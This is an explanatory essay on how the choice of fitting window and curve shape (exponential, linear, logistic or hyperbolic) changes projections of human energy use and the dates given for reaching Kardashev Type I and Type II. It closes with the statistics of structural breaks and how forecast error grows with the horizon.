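An analyst in 1973 who tried all four start dates would have found growth of about 3% every time and, if anything, the fastest growth in the most recent period. This result would usually be considered robust, but projecting it forward failed almost at once. Growth at the 1950–1973 rate would have taken American energy use to about 440 quads in 2025, 4.6 times the actual figure. Even the more cautious 2.8% would have taken it to 316 quads.

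The steady decline in growth rates down the first American table, from 2.9% to zero, appeared only after 1973. Trying several start dates shows whether the growth rate has changed in the past, but it can't reveal a change that comes just after the data end.

Extrapolating from the world data errs in the other direction, giving a rate that is too low. According to the Encyclopédie's figures, energy use grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 1800 to 1950, and 1.4% a year from 1900 to 1950. Someone working in 1950 could reasonably have settled on a little over 1%, but over the next twenty years energy use grew at 4.4% a year. Kardashev's two assumptions, 1% in 1964 and 4% at the end of the decade, happen to be close to these two rates. The data would have supported either assumption, depending on which period he used.

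Growth rates measured over long periods change less when new data are added. Adding 52 years of data lowered the American growth rate measured from 1655 by 0.4 percentage points and the rate measured from 1950 by 2 points. The stability of the rate from 1655 doesn't make it accurate, since it fell only slightly even though growth had nearly stopped.

### Published dates for Type I and Type II

Published projections usually give a single date, which hides the choices of window and target. Comparing four of these projections, along with Kardashev's 1% growth restarted from today's level, shows how much each choice affects the date.

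Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, had the same purpose as Murphy. They started from a forecast of 17 TW for 2010 and assumed 2% annual growth rather than fitting a rate to data. Energy use would reach 127 TW in about a century, a level they chose because the waste heat would then warm the planet by one watt per square metre. It would match all the sunlight falling on the Earth (174,000 TW) after 466 years, and the Sun's output after 1,533. They concluded that a civilization has to stop growing within a few hundred years.

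Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, treat their projection as a forecast. Most of the paper is about silver particles in alcohol, which assemble into conducting chains under a voltage. At the end, the researchers extend the idea to civilizations and fit an exponential with 1.5% annual growth to about two hundred years of world energy use. The curve reaches the sunlight arriving at the Earth's surface around 2600, the Sun's output around 4100 and the galaxy's around 5600.

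The paper's formula is P = e^(0.015t), with P in watts, and it fits the data only if t is the calendar year. It gives 0.53 TW for 1800 and 15 TW for 2024, which is reasonable for such a simple curve. But for the year 1000 it gives 3.3 megawatts, enough to feed about 33,000 people. The paper extends the curve more than 3,500 years forwards, even though it breaks down within 800 years when extended backwards. The text also disagrees with the graph. The text says that civilization, if it survives, will "inevitably" reach Type I within 200 to 500 years and Type II another 3,000 to 10,000 years later. On the graph, Type I is more than 570 years away and Type II comes 1,500 years after that.

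Jonathan Jiang of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and colleagues made a more elaborate estimate, described in Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022). They considered simple exponential growth too optimistic and instead modelled each energy source separately, using climate policy and the outlooks of bodies like the International Energy Agency. They concluded that humanity's power use would reach 10^16 watts in 2371.

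Jiang and colleagues put energy use in 2018 at 19 TW, so reaching 10^16 watts by that date, 353 years later, would take average growth of 1.8% a year. This is almost exactly the world's average since 1800, and well above Kardashev's 1%. Since they also expect growth to slow or even reverse in the near term, it would have to exceed 1.8% afterwards. Policy outlooks cover a few decades, so they provide little evidence about growth in the 2200s. The detailed model still relies mostly on an exponential projection, though a less visible one.

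In the table below, the published date is the year each projection reaches its own Type I threshold. The last two columns start every projection from 20 TW in 2024 and apply the same two thresholds to all. The 1% row is a recalculation, since Kardashev set Type I at the energy use of 1964.

| Projection | Growth | Data behind the rate | Own threshold | Published date | Date for 10^16 W | Date for 1.74 × 10^17 W |
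|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's 1%, restarted | 1% | None | 10^16 W | 2645 | 2645 | 2931 |
| Han and colleagues | 1.5% | World, about 200 years | Sunlight at the surface | 2600 | 2438 | 2629 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.8% (implied) | Policy and energy outlooks | 10^16 W | 2371 | 2374 | 2535 |
| Dutil and Dumas | 2% | None | 1.74 × 10^17 W | 2476 | 2335 | 2478 |
| Murphy | 2.3% | US since 1650, rounded down | Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 2411 | 2294 | 2418 |

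The published dates span 274 years. With a common threshold of 10^16 watts they span 351 years, and with the higher threshold 513. The published dates understate how much the projections differ because the slowest growth rate happens to be paired with a low threshold and some of the fastest with high ones. Dutil and Dumas's published date is 169 years earlier than that of the 1% projection. With the same threshold it would be about 310 years earlier, but their threshold is 17 times higher, which delays their date by 143 years at 2% growth.

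Using the higher threshold for Type I instead of the lower one delays the projected date by 286 years at 1% growth and 124 years at 2.3%. The date therefore depends a good deal on both the definition and the growth rate, and comparing dates without checking the definition is close to meaningless.

Estimates of when energy use will reach Type II, the Sun's total output, range from 3361 (Murphy) to 5164 (Kardashev), a spread of about 1,800 years. Nearly all of this spread comes from the difference in growth rates, since using the same starting level and solar output for both estimates only reduces it to about 1,730 years.

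The start-date tables produce an even wider range of dates, even though the method is the same throughout. If energy use grew from 20 TW in 2024 at the world's growth rate since 1950, it would reach 1.74 × 10^17 watts in 2362. It would reach that level in 2537 at the rate since 1800, and in 3896 at the rate since the year 1000.

### Choosing a window to suit a conclusion

It is usually possible to get a desired growth rate by choosing a reasonable-looking period to measure. American energy use fell by 8% in 2020, during the pandemic. It shrank by an average of 0.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, but grew by 1.4% a year from 2020 to 2025. If the second rate continued, energy use would rise a thousandfold in under 500 years.

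There is a ready-made story to go with the second window. The EIA expects American electricity demand to grow faster through 2027 than at any time since 2000, mostly because of data centers. A writer who believes that this has restarted growth could begin in 2020 and say, accurately, that energy use has risen by 7% in five years. A writer who believes that rich countries have stopped needing more energy could begin in 2007, the record year, and show a fall. Neither has to misstate a number. (In the first half of 2026, total American energy use was 0.7% lower than a year earlier, so the first writer might want to wait for the full-year data.)

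Growth rates are easiest to manipulate over short windows, because an unusual year at one end changes the rate by the size of the anomaly divided by the length of the window. An 8% dip changes a five-year average growth rate by about 1.7 percentage points and a 100-year average by less than 0.1. The start date still matters over long windows. Moving the start of the American window from 1930 to 1935, after the Depression had cut energy use, raises average annual growth up to 2025 from 1.5% to 1.7%, which more than triples the projection for 2525.

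Most selective windows are probably accidents. People start where their data start, and that date is set for administrative reasons. The Statistical Review's figures begin in 1965, during the fastest growth in energy use the world has ever had, so the default window for world energy begins near a peak in the growth rate. The paper on interstellar missions used 1980 to 2007, which ends just before a financial crisis. Selection can also happen more subtly, when a researcher tries a window, gets an implausible rate, finds a good reason to drop the early data, and stops once the rate looks plausible. Even if every step is honest, the result still depends on what the researcher considered plausible.

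A round number of years can also make a chosen growth rate look like a finding. Murphy used 2.3% a year for convenience, but the American series gives the same rate from 1825 to 2025. He could have presented it as the result of a two-century study, and no one would have questioned it.

Reporting the growth rate for every start date protects against a selective choice and shows readers how much the rate depends on it. The table gives the rate from about every tenth year since 1900 and from a few earlier years, ending in 2024 for the world and 2025 for the United States.

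| Start | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 (US 1805) | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 1850 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 1880 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 1900 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 1910 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 1920 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1930 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 1940 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 1950 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 1960 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 1970 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 1990 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 2000 | 2.0% | −0.05% |

The estimate that world energy use has grown at about 2% a year over the last two centuries is fairly robust, since every start date in the table gives a rate between 1.8% and 2.7%. Growth in 2025 was also close to this, at 1.7%, according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). No single rate describes the United States as well, because the American figure depends mainly on the start date chosen.

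A second safeguard is to check whether the reason for choosing a window also holds for another series. Starting at the oil crisis gives a growth rate of 0.5% for the United States, but the nearest start date in the world table, 1970, gives 2.0%. If the oil crisis marked the end of an era in energy use, the choice of window still requires an explanation of why the change doesn't appear in the world figures.

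Reporting every start date also has a weakness, which is that the windows overlap. All fourteen in the world column include the years from 2000 to 2024, and thirteen include the 1990s, so their growth rates are similar partly because they share data. A reader who counts them as fourteen independent confirmations of 2% will be far too confident. Periods that don't overlap better show how much growth can vary, and for the world their rates range from 0.9% to 4.4%.

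## Exponential, linear or S-shaped: what the data can tell apart

Every growth rate so far depends on the start date and on the assumption that energy use grows exponentially. Straight lines and S-shaped curves fit some of the same records about as well as exponentials do. Curves that agree over the whole record can differ by a factor of ten a century after the last observation.

### One exponential, two growth rates

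Soon after Murphy published his curve for American energy use, a reader pointed out that actual use had been falling further below it for decades. Murphy replied in another Do the Math post, *Does the Logistic Shoe Fit?*, where he refitted the data in several ways. Fitting an exponential to the logarithms of energy use gave a growth rate of 3.0% a year, while fitting one to energy use in plain units gave 1.8%. After 500 years, projections at those two rates differ by a factor of about 400.

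Both fits use least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. In logarithms, an error depends only on the ratio between the curve and the data, so a curve that is 10% too high counts the same in 1655 as in 2010. In plain units, 10% of American energy use was 0.0002 quads in 1655 and 9.5 quads in 2010. After squaring, the error in 2010 counts more than two billion times as much.

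A fit in plain units therefore gives almost no weight to the colonial data and much of the nineteenth century. This has nearly the same effect as choosing a later start date, and the 1.8% rate is close to the 1.7% average growth between 1950 and 2010.

The better weighting depends on how the errors vary from year to year. Plain units make sense if the typical error is the same number of quads in every year, and logarithms make sense if it is the same percentage. The estimate for 1655 could not plausibly be off by several quads, so the percentage assumption is closer to correct, even though logarithms give more weight to rough guesses about colonial energy use.

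If American energy use had followed one exponential with some noise, both methods would have found about the same rate. Instead, Murphy's 3.0% curve fits well until about 1980 and then runs far too high, while his 1.8% curve misses most of the data. The most likely explanation is that an exponential is the wrong shape for the data.

### A plateau or a peak

Murphy then tried the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling L:

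P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when P reaches half of L and grows fastest in absolute terms.

He applied the logistic curve in two ways. In his "sustainable" scenario, yearly energy use follows the curve and levels off. In his "finite resource" scenario, the curve describes the total energy Americans have used to date, as it might if they depended on a fixed stock of fossil fuel. Yearly use is then the slope of the curve, so it rises to a peak and falls back towards zero.

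| Fitted in | Plateau curve | Peak curve |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms | Midpoint in 1973, ceiling of 4.4 TW | Peak in 2009, just above 3.1 TW |
| Plain units | Midpoint in 1971, ceiling of 4.2 TW (127 quads) | Peak in 2013, 3.4 TW (101 quads) |

Both curves fit recent decades far better than the exponential. Some improvement was guaranteed, because a logistic curve has three parameters instead of two and approaches an exponential when its ceiling is high enough. But the exponential fits so poorly after 1980 that the extra parameter can't fully explain the difference.

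Murphy found no reason in the data to prefer either the plateau or the peak. "The math is happy with either, at this point," he wrote, calling this a severe warning to anyone who wants to extrapolate.

Business forecasters have the same problem. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) fits one logistic curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and gets very different forecasts. Modis, who had by then fitted such curves for 22 years, thinks the choice between them depends on whether Microsoft is a passing phenomenon or here to stay, which its past revenue can't settle. Murphy's choice likewise depends on whether the United States can replace fossil fuels.

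Fifteen more years of American data now allow a test, although the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) has dropped the substitution method it used when Murphy wrote. CleanTechnica's *Nonfossil Fuel Sources Accounted for 21% of U.S. Energy Consumption in 2020* (2021), a reprint of an EIA announcement, gives American energy use in 2020 as 93 quads by that method. The EIA now gives 88.9 quads for the same year. The gap between the two methods had grown to about 5 quads by 2022, so the EIA's figure of about 96 quads for 2025 corresponds to roughly 101 by the old method.

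Murphy doesn't give the steepness k of his logistic curves, but it must be between about 3% and 4% for them to pass anywhere near the historical data, so the table uses that range. Both exponentials in the table start from the actual level in 2010, about 98 quads by the old method, which favors the 3.0% curve.

| Curve | Quads in 2025 | Quads in 2110 | Quads in 2510 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3.0% | 154 | 2,000 | 320 million |
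| Exponential, 1.8% | 128 | 590 | 790,000 |
| Plateau, fitted in logarithms | 109–117 | 130–131 | 132 |
| Plateau, fitted in plain units | 106–114 | 125–127 | 127 |
| Peak, fitted in plain units | 95–98 | 8–20 | Under 0.0002 |
| Peak, fitted in logarithms | 84–88 | 6–16 | Under 0.0002 |

The actual figure of about 101 quads is between the plateau curves and the peak curves. The peak curve from the plain-units fit comes closest. Comparing it with the new figure of 96 quads, without allowing for the accounting change, would wrongly make it look exactly right.

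This success has little to do with the idea behind the curve, which was that the country would run short of fossil fuel. Energy use stayed flat even as American fossil fuel production rose from 58 quads in 2010 to 90 in 2025 and the country went from importing a net 22 quads of energy a year to exporting a net 11. A forecast that energy use would stay at its 2010 level would have been at least as accurate as any of Murphy's curves.

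None of this contradicts Murphy, who said that he wasn't predicting anything and that probably none of the curves described reality well. But he ranked the exponential worst of the three, and the data since then support that ranking.

### A straight line through the world's data

World energy use hasn't levelled off as American use has, so the alternative to an exponential is a straight line. Gurovich fitted both to the data since 1965. The exponential grows at 2.01% a year (with a stated error of 0.03 percentage points), and the line rises by 0.244 TW a year. Both fits have an R² of 0.987, meaning that each accounts for 98.7% of the variance in the data.

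An R² that high is weak evidence for any particular curve, because nearly any smooth rising curve will closely fit a series that quadruples. Both fits have a typical error of about half a terawatt, or two years of growth.

Gurovich also uses the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data of the same kind. It favours the line by 5.5 points, well within the difference's standard error of about 18. Gurovich repeats the fits with less weight on the early years, assuming their figures are uncertain by 5 to 10%, and still can't tell the two models apart.

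Beyond 2024, they are easy to separate. The table starts both from 20.16 TW in that year.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential at 2.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 23 TW | 25 TW |
| 2050 | 27 TW | 34 TW |
| 2100 | 39 TW | 93 TW |
| 2524 | 142 TW | 470,000 TW |
| 3024 | 264 TW | 11 billion TW |

Gurovich's exponential reaches the Sun's output around the year 3547, just under 1,600 years after 1964. (Gurovich gives the wait as about 3,500 years, apparently confusing it with the calendar year.) The straight line takes 1.6 × 10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Gurovich calls this conflict "Kardashev's Conundrum" and proposes to resolve it with a new scale involving Bitcoin, but that scale doesn't help determine which curve fits better.

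A straight line and an exponential can look alike in the record despite their very different futures. At 2% a year, an exponential takes about 50 years to grow by a factor of e, so it bends only slightly over sixty years. The real series also grew faster than 2% at first, which made it straighter than a true exponential. More data would help before long, since the projections differ by about 10% in 2035. For 2025, a straight line from 20.16 TW implies growth of 1.2% and the exponential implies 2.0%. Actual growth was 1.7%, which doesn't clearly favour either.

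### What the fit can and can't refute

Gurovich is right to reject 1% growth as a description of energy use from 1965 to 2024, since its squared errors add up to more than a hundred times those of a straight line. But this barely affects Kardashev's 1%, which he meant as a cautious long-run average. After sixty years of growth at twice that rate, the average needed to reach the Sun's output in 5164, the date he gave, has fallen only from 1% to 0.975% a year.

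The paper also states several times that observed growth is "sub-exponential", meaning slower than any exponential in the long run. This contradicts its main result, because if a line and an exponential fit equally well, the data don't show that growth is slower than exponential. The rejection of 1% growth doesn't support the claim either, because energy use grew faster than that.

According to the paper, energy use grows too slowly to approach a star's output, so aliens are unlikely to build structures that enclose stars, which would explain why astronomers haven't found any. Gurovich presents this as one of three independent arguments, alongside limits from waste heat and from the efficiency of collecting starlight. The statistical argument works only if the straight line is the right curve, and the paper's results leave that unsettled, so the case depends on the physical limits.

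The paper also objects that an exponential with positive growth rises every year, whereas world energy use fell in 2009 and 2020, and it calls this a structural falsification. A rising straight line also rises every year, so by this standard the data falsify linear growth too. But a trend is normally a claim about the average path, which a few years of decline don't refute.

The other objection is that years of high growth tend to follow each other, with a correlation of 0.35 between growth in one year and the next. Gurovich treats this as evidence against exponential growth because the simplest random model of exponential growth has independent yearly changes. But growth can come in runs of good and bad years and still average 2% for centuries. The paper has good evidence against independent yearly changes, but much less against a constant average rate.

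The same goes for its test of whether yearly changes follow a bell curve. They don't, mainly because of a few large falls. However, the test uses changes in terawatts, which typically get larger as the total does under exponential growth, so they wouldn't follow a single bell curve even if the percentage changes did.

Memory does undermine the stated precision of ±0.03 points, as Gurovich acknowledges. If energy use is above the trend one year, it will probably be above it the next year too, so sixty yearly figures contain much less information than sixty independent ones. A common approximation for the effective number of observations, when neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ, is

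n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The paper says the errors around the trend are more strongly correlated than the yearly changes, but it doesn't say by how much. With a correlation of 0.8, sixty observations would be equivalent to about seven independent ones, and the error in the growth rate would be roughly ±0.09 points. With 0.9, they would be equivalent to about three, and the error would be ±0.13 points. The comparison between the line and the exponential also becomes less decisive, because the standard error of 18 assumes that the years are independent.

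The growth rate is even less certain than that suggests. Gurovich fits the energy values rather than their logarithms, which gives later years more weight, as in Murphy's 1.8% fit. The first and last figures in the same data, 4.95 and 20.16 TW, imply growth of 2.4% a year. With the substitution method, Gurovich gets 1.85%, but the 1965 figure also rises by 55%, from 4.95 to 7.66 TW. Substitution should have added only a few percent in 1965, so something else must have changed as well.

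Gurovich predicts growth within the 95% interval, 1.94% to 2.08%, and says that growth consistently outside it over the coming decades would falsify the exponential. That test is too strict, because the interval describes uncertainty about the average of the past sixty years. The average of the next twenty could easily fall outside it without any change in the underlying process. If the interval captured all the uncertainty, the date when energy use equals the Sun's output would fall within a span of about 106 years, some fifteen centuries from now. The straight line fits the data just as well and puts that date more than a quadrillion years later.

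### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

The ceiling of a logistic curve has almost no effect on the early data, so it is hard to estimate from them. Even if growth must eventually level off, this makes a logistic projection less safe than it might seem compared with a linear or exponential one.

Long before the midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling L and early growth rate k is nearly equal to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling the ceiling and delaying the midpoint by ln 2 / k (23 years when k is 3%) leaves this expression unchanged. An analyst with only early data can therefore measure k quite well but can't tell a low ceiling with an early midpoint from a high ceiling with a late one. The two curves differ only in how far they fall below the exponential, and that shortfall, as a fraction of the exponential, is exactly P/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. When energy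 use has reached 5% of its ceiling, the logistic curve is 5% below the exponential, a difference that an ordinary recession could hide.

In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, Benjamin Wagenvoort (2026) measured how badly this affects forecasts. He simulated growth along a logistic curve with a known ceiling, added a little noise, and fitted a new logistic curve to fifty yearly observations. He did this 10,000 times for each of many stopping points.

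When the observations stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was only 40% of the true value, and half of the estimates were between 20% and 55%. These results came from a fitting method whose assumptions about noise exactly matched the noise in the data. The more common method, least squares on untransformed data, had a better median of 70%, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times it. Estimates of the ceiling remained too low until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate were about right throughout.

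Wagenvoort found a way to correct the bias by simulating data with the estimated growth rate and noise, measuring how far off the estimated ceiling usually is, and adjusting for it. At 5% of the curve, this brings the median estimate close to the true value, with half of the estimates between 60% and 125% of it. The correction only works if the model of the noise is right and the data follow an S-curve, so it would fail if the growth rate stayed constant.

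Practitioners had noticed long before that fitted S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis warns that a fitted curve flattens "as early and as low as it is allowed", and compensates by fitting several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, "within reason". *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, gives the same warning and adds that noisier data make the bias worse.

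Both rely on work by Modis and Alain Debecker for the size of the error. Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* provides look-up tables based on some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by 20%, with 95% confidence.

To look up the error in these tables, a forecaster has to know how much of the curve the data cover, which depends on the ceiling they are trying to estimate. In Wagenvoort's simulations, someone who had seen 5% of the curve would typically conclude that they had seen 12 or 13%, and would look up the wrong error. The tables also apply only if the process is logistic. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) notes the more practical problem that the fit becomes reliable only after most of the growth has happened, when a forecast is no longer much use.

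World energy use shows how little the data can say about a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises:

growth rate = k × (1 − P/L)

Between 1970 and 2000, energy use was typically 10 TW and grew by an average of 2.1% a year. Since 2000, it has typically been 17 TW and has grown by an average of either 2.0% or 1.7% a year, depending on which source supplies the figure for 2000. A rate of 2.0% implies a ceiling of about 160 TW, while 1.7% implies a ceiling of about 47 TW. If growth had stayed at 2.1%, there would be no sign of a ceiling.

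American data reach much further along the curve, and Murphy's two ceilings, 4.2 and 4.4 TW, agree well. But US energy use stalled at about 3.4 TW by the old accounting, so both ceilings now look too high, whereas the usual bias is toward ceilings that are too low. This suggests that growth stopped more abruptly than a logistic curve allows. The mismatch is consistent with Modis's view that the method needs a stable population competing for a limited resource. He considered the United States a poor candidate because it took 150 years to take shape and its population kept changing.

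The estimated ceiling depends on which S-shaped curve is fitted. A logistic curve is steepest at half of its ceiling, and a Gompertz curve at 37%. If the curve for American energy use was steepest at about 64 quads, as in Murphy's plain-units fit, the ceiling would be 127 quads on a logistic curve and 173 on a Gompertz curve. Wagenvoort compared 120 historical series on the spread of technologies and found that asymmetric curves described them better than the logistic.

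His forecast for solar power uses everything learned from those series, but its range is still very wide over a horizon of only about 25 years. The median for 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 9 TW, and the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 54 TW. The upper end is more than twice the world's present energy use.

Growth may resume after a plateau. Modis describes successive S-curves, each starting near the top of the last, and *Forecasting* gives the example of the early spread of COVID-19 in America, which went through two logistic steps between March and July 2020. A curve that fit the first step well would not have predicted the second.

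### Growth that speeds up

Exponential, linear and logistic curves all have a percentage growth rate that stays constant or falls. Over the very long run, population and economic output have done the opposite. Writers who model this often use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level:

growth rate = a × P^b

With b above zero, each doubling of P raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^b and shortens the next doubling by the same factor. If b is 1, the doublings might take 100 years, then 50, then 25, and so on. These periods add up to only 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before a finite date T. The solution is

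P(t) = C / (T − t)^(1/b)

where C is a constant.

The best-known example is *Doomsday* (1960) by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted this curve to two thousand years of world population estimates, found b close to 1, and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kaplan was sure that curves of this sort would fail. The growth rate peaked within a few years of publication, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

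World energy use also looked hyperbolic until about 1970. Its growth rate rose from 0.9% a year in the early nineteenth century to 4.4% between 1950 and 1970. A hyperbola through the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's figures for 1800, 1900 and 1970 has a b of about 0.4 and becomes infinite in the 2050s. The curve is about 40% too high for 1950, an error that a forecaster in 1970 might have attributed to the Depression and the war. For 2024 it gives nearly 100 TW, five times the actual level, because growth stopped accelerating soon after 1970.

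Robin Hanson's economics paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) proposes a different explanation for the acceleration. It fits estimates of world economic output over two million years with a series of exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. In this fit, output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters and about every 900 years among farmers. Industry's doubling time is about six years, which is faster than the world economy has actually grown over any long period, because in the fit the shift from farming to industry is still going on.

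Hanson's growth modes and a hyperbola can both fit the same rough prehistoric data, but they have different implications for forecasting. On a hyperbola, growth speeds up continuously, so past acceleration helps predict future growth. With separate modes, growth stays steady until something new replaces it, and data from one mode can't be used to predict the rate or timing of the next. Someone in 1500 with perfect records of the farming era would have measured growth of about 0.08% a year and expected output to rise by half over the next five centuries, but energy use alone has risen at least 29-fold since 1800.

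Von Foerster and Hanson modelled quantities other than energy, so neither model gives direct evidence about energy use. World energy series before 1800 are mostly population estimates multiplied by a constant, so any acceleration in them comes from the population estimates. Both models still count against the idea that humanity has one natural growth rate that a longer record would measure more accurately. If Hanson is right, a growth rate averaged across two modes matches the rate of neither mode.

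If every country's energy use grew at its own constant rate, the world's growth rate would climb steadily towards that of the fastest-growing country, so the world's rate can stay constant only if some countries' rates change. A reader commenting on Murphy's post observed that when several exponentials add up, the fastest one eventually dominates. At the time, Uganda's population was growing by 2.69% a year, a rate that would take it from 32 million in 2009 to 457 billion in 360 years.

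Hanson noted that each of his growth modes grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. From only two transitions, he tentatively suggested that another mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. If energy use kept pace with output and doubled every ten days, it would rise from 20 TW to the power of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth in about 130 days. Waste heat would stop that growth sooner, so an economy growing that fast would have to use far less energy per unit of output almost from the start.

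## What statistics says about how far back to fit

The transitions between Hanson's growth modes are extreme cases of what statisticians call a structural break, a date when the process behind a series changes and its earlier growth rate no longer applies. A longer fitting window averages out more of the random variation, but it is more likely to include years before a break, when energy use grew for other reasons and at a different rate.

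### Random error and bias

Suppose the average growth rate of energy use changed 50 years ago, and random shocks typically push growth in a single year 2 percentage points above or below the average. Averaging growth over the 50 years since then gives an estimate of the current rate with a standard error of 2/√50, or 0.28 percentage points.

Adding the 50 years before the break reduces the random error to 2/√100, or 0.20 points. But if growth in those years differed by d, the estimate is also off by half of d, since half the data come from the old process. With v₁ years before the break, v₂ years after it and yearly shocks of size s, the two errors combine as

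mean squared error = (d × v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² + s²/(v₁ + v₂)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the random error. The table gives the square root of their sum, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of earlier years that minimizes the error.

| Change in growth rate at the break | Error with 50 years | Error with 100 years | Best number of earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
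| None | 0.28 | 0.20 | All |
| 0.2 points | 0.28 | 0.22 | All |
| 0.4 points | 0.28 | 0.28 | 17 |
| 1 point | 0.28 | 0.54 | 2 |

If the growth rate changed by one percentage point, including the earlier years in the fit nearly doubles the error in the estimated rate. After 500 years, the projected level would typically be off by a factor of 15 instead of 4. If the rate changed by only 0.2 points, including the earlier years reduces the error.

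The break-even point of 0.4 follows from a general rule. Adding all the earlier years helps when

d < s × √(1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two periods' measured growth rates. Earlier data are therefore worth including when the change in growth is too small to measure reliably. But some changes are large enough for the earlier data to increase the error, yet still too small to detect. The usual significance test requires a difference of about two standard errors, which is 0.8 points here. If the true change were 0.6 points, including the earlier data would raise the error from 0.28 to 0.36, and the test would miss the change about two times in three.

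Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that including some data from before the last break can improve a forecast, although the standard advice is to use only data from after it. When shocks are the same size before and after the break, their formula gives the best share of pre-break years in the window as s²/(2v₂d²). The last column of the table comes from this formula. The window should include more pre-break data when the break is small or recent, or when shocks were smaller before it. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, finds that including pre-break data can also help when forecasting several series that share a long-run trend.

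The gain can be tiny, though. With a one-point break, adding the best two years lowers the error by about 1%.

Older energy data are probably less useful because earlier shocks were larger. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, report that yearly growth in American GDP per head had a standard deviation of 7.8% from 1901 to 1946 and 2.4% from 1947 to 2014. These figures are for GDP, not energy use, but the Depression and the wars disrupted both. In the 50-year example, adding 50 earlier years with shocks above about 3.5% makes the estimate worse unless the analyst gives those years less weight, even if the average growth rate never changed.

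### Finding the breaks

An analyst rarely knows in advance how many breaks there were or when they happened. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed the theory for estimating the dates and testing the number. Their method divides the series into segments, fits each one separately, and picks the dates that give the smallest sum of squared errors. Tests then show whether an extra break improves the fit by more than chance would.

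There are about 1.3 million ways to place three breaks in a series of 200 yearly growth rates. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) avoids trying them all by using dynamic programming, which builds the best division of a long series from the best divisions of shorter stretches. This requires at most one fit for each possible unbroken stretch of the series, or about 20,000 fits for 200 years.

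The method can date breaks inaccurately in short series. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, and the method put the break at the 62nd on average. Dating a break too early leaves years from the old process in the window. With 200 observations and a large break in the middle, the average estimate was off by only one or two observations.

A full test on energy use needs the yearly series, but average growth rates by period are enough for a rough one. World energy use grew by 1.4% a year from 1900 to 1950, 4.4% a year from 1950 to 1970, and 2.0% a year since then. If yearly shocks to growth have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the rise in the growth rate around 1950 is 5.7 standard errors and the fall around 1970 is 4.6. American growth fell from 2.8% a year between 1850 and 1973 to 0.5% a year afterwards, a drop of about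 7 standard errors.

These figures overstate the evidence for the breaks, because the dates were chosen after looking at the data. Searching for the most dramatic date raises the usual threshold for significance from about two standard errors to about three. If shocks carry over from year to year, all three figures would shrink by about a quarter, but they would still exceed the higher threshold. A constant growth rate with random shocks is therefore a poor description of either series.

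The breaks affect the two series differently. World growth sped up and then slowed again, so the average from 1900 to 1970 was 2.3%, close to the rate since. Adding those 70 years to a window that starts in 1970 passes the break-even test, even though growth was slower than the recent rate in one period and faster in another. American growth has mostly fallen, so older data pull the estimate further from the current rate. Pesaran and Timmermann also distinguish breaks that reverse each other from breaks that form a trend.

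### How the error grows with the horizon

A log-linear fit treats each departure from the trend as temporary, so if a recession cuts energy use by 5%, the projection for fifty years later hardly changes. In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of energy use changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and each shock permanently shifts the level of energy use.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) prefer a random walk to a fitted trend for forecasting the costs of technologies, because it was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. Under a random walk, sixty years of energy data also give a much less precise estimate of the growth rate. With yearly shocks of 2%, the standard error is 2/√60, or 0.26 percentage points, compared with the 0.03 points that Gurovich gives for his fitted exponential.

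In a random walk, the best estimate of the growth rate uses only the first and last figures. The yearly figures in between help measure the size of the shocks, but only a longer record improves the estimate of the rate.

The error of a projection follows in a few steps. Let μ be the true average growth rate. After H years,

ln P(H) = ln P(0) + μH + (sum of H future shocks)

The forecaster doesn't know μ and uses m, the average growth over the last N years, which differs from μ by the average of N past shocks. The projection is ln P(0) + mH, so its error is

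H(μ − m) + (sum of H future shocks)

If the shocks are independent and each has variance s², the sum of H of them has variance s²H. The average of N past shocks has variance s²/N, and multiplying the average by H multiplies its variance by H². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

variance = s²H + s²H²/N

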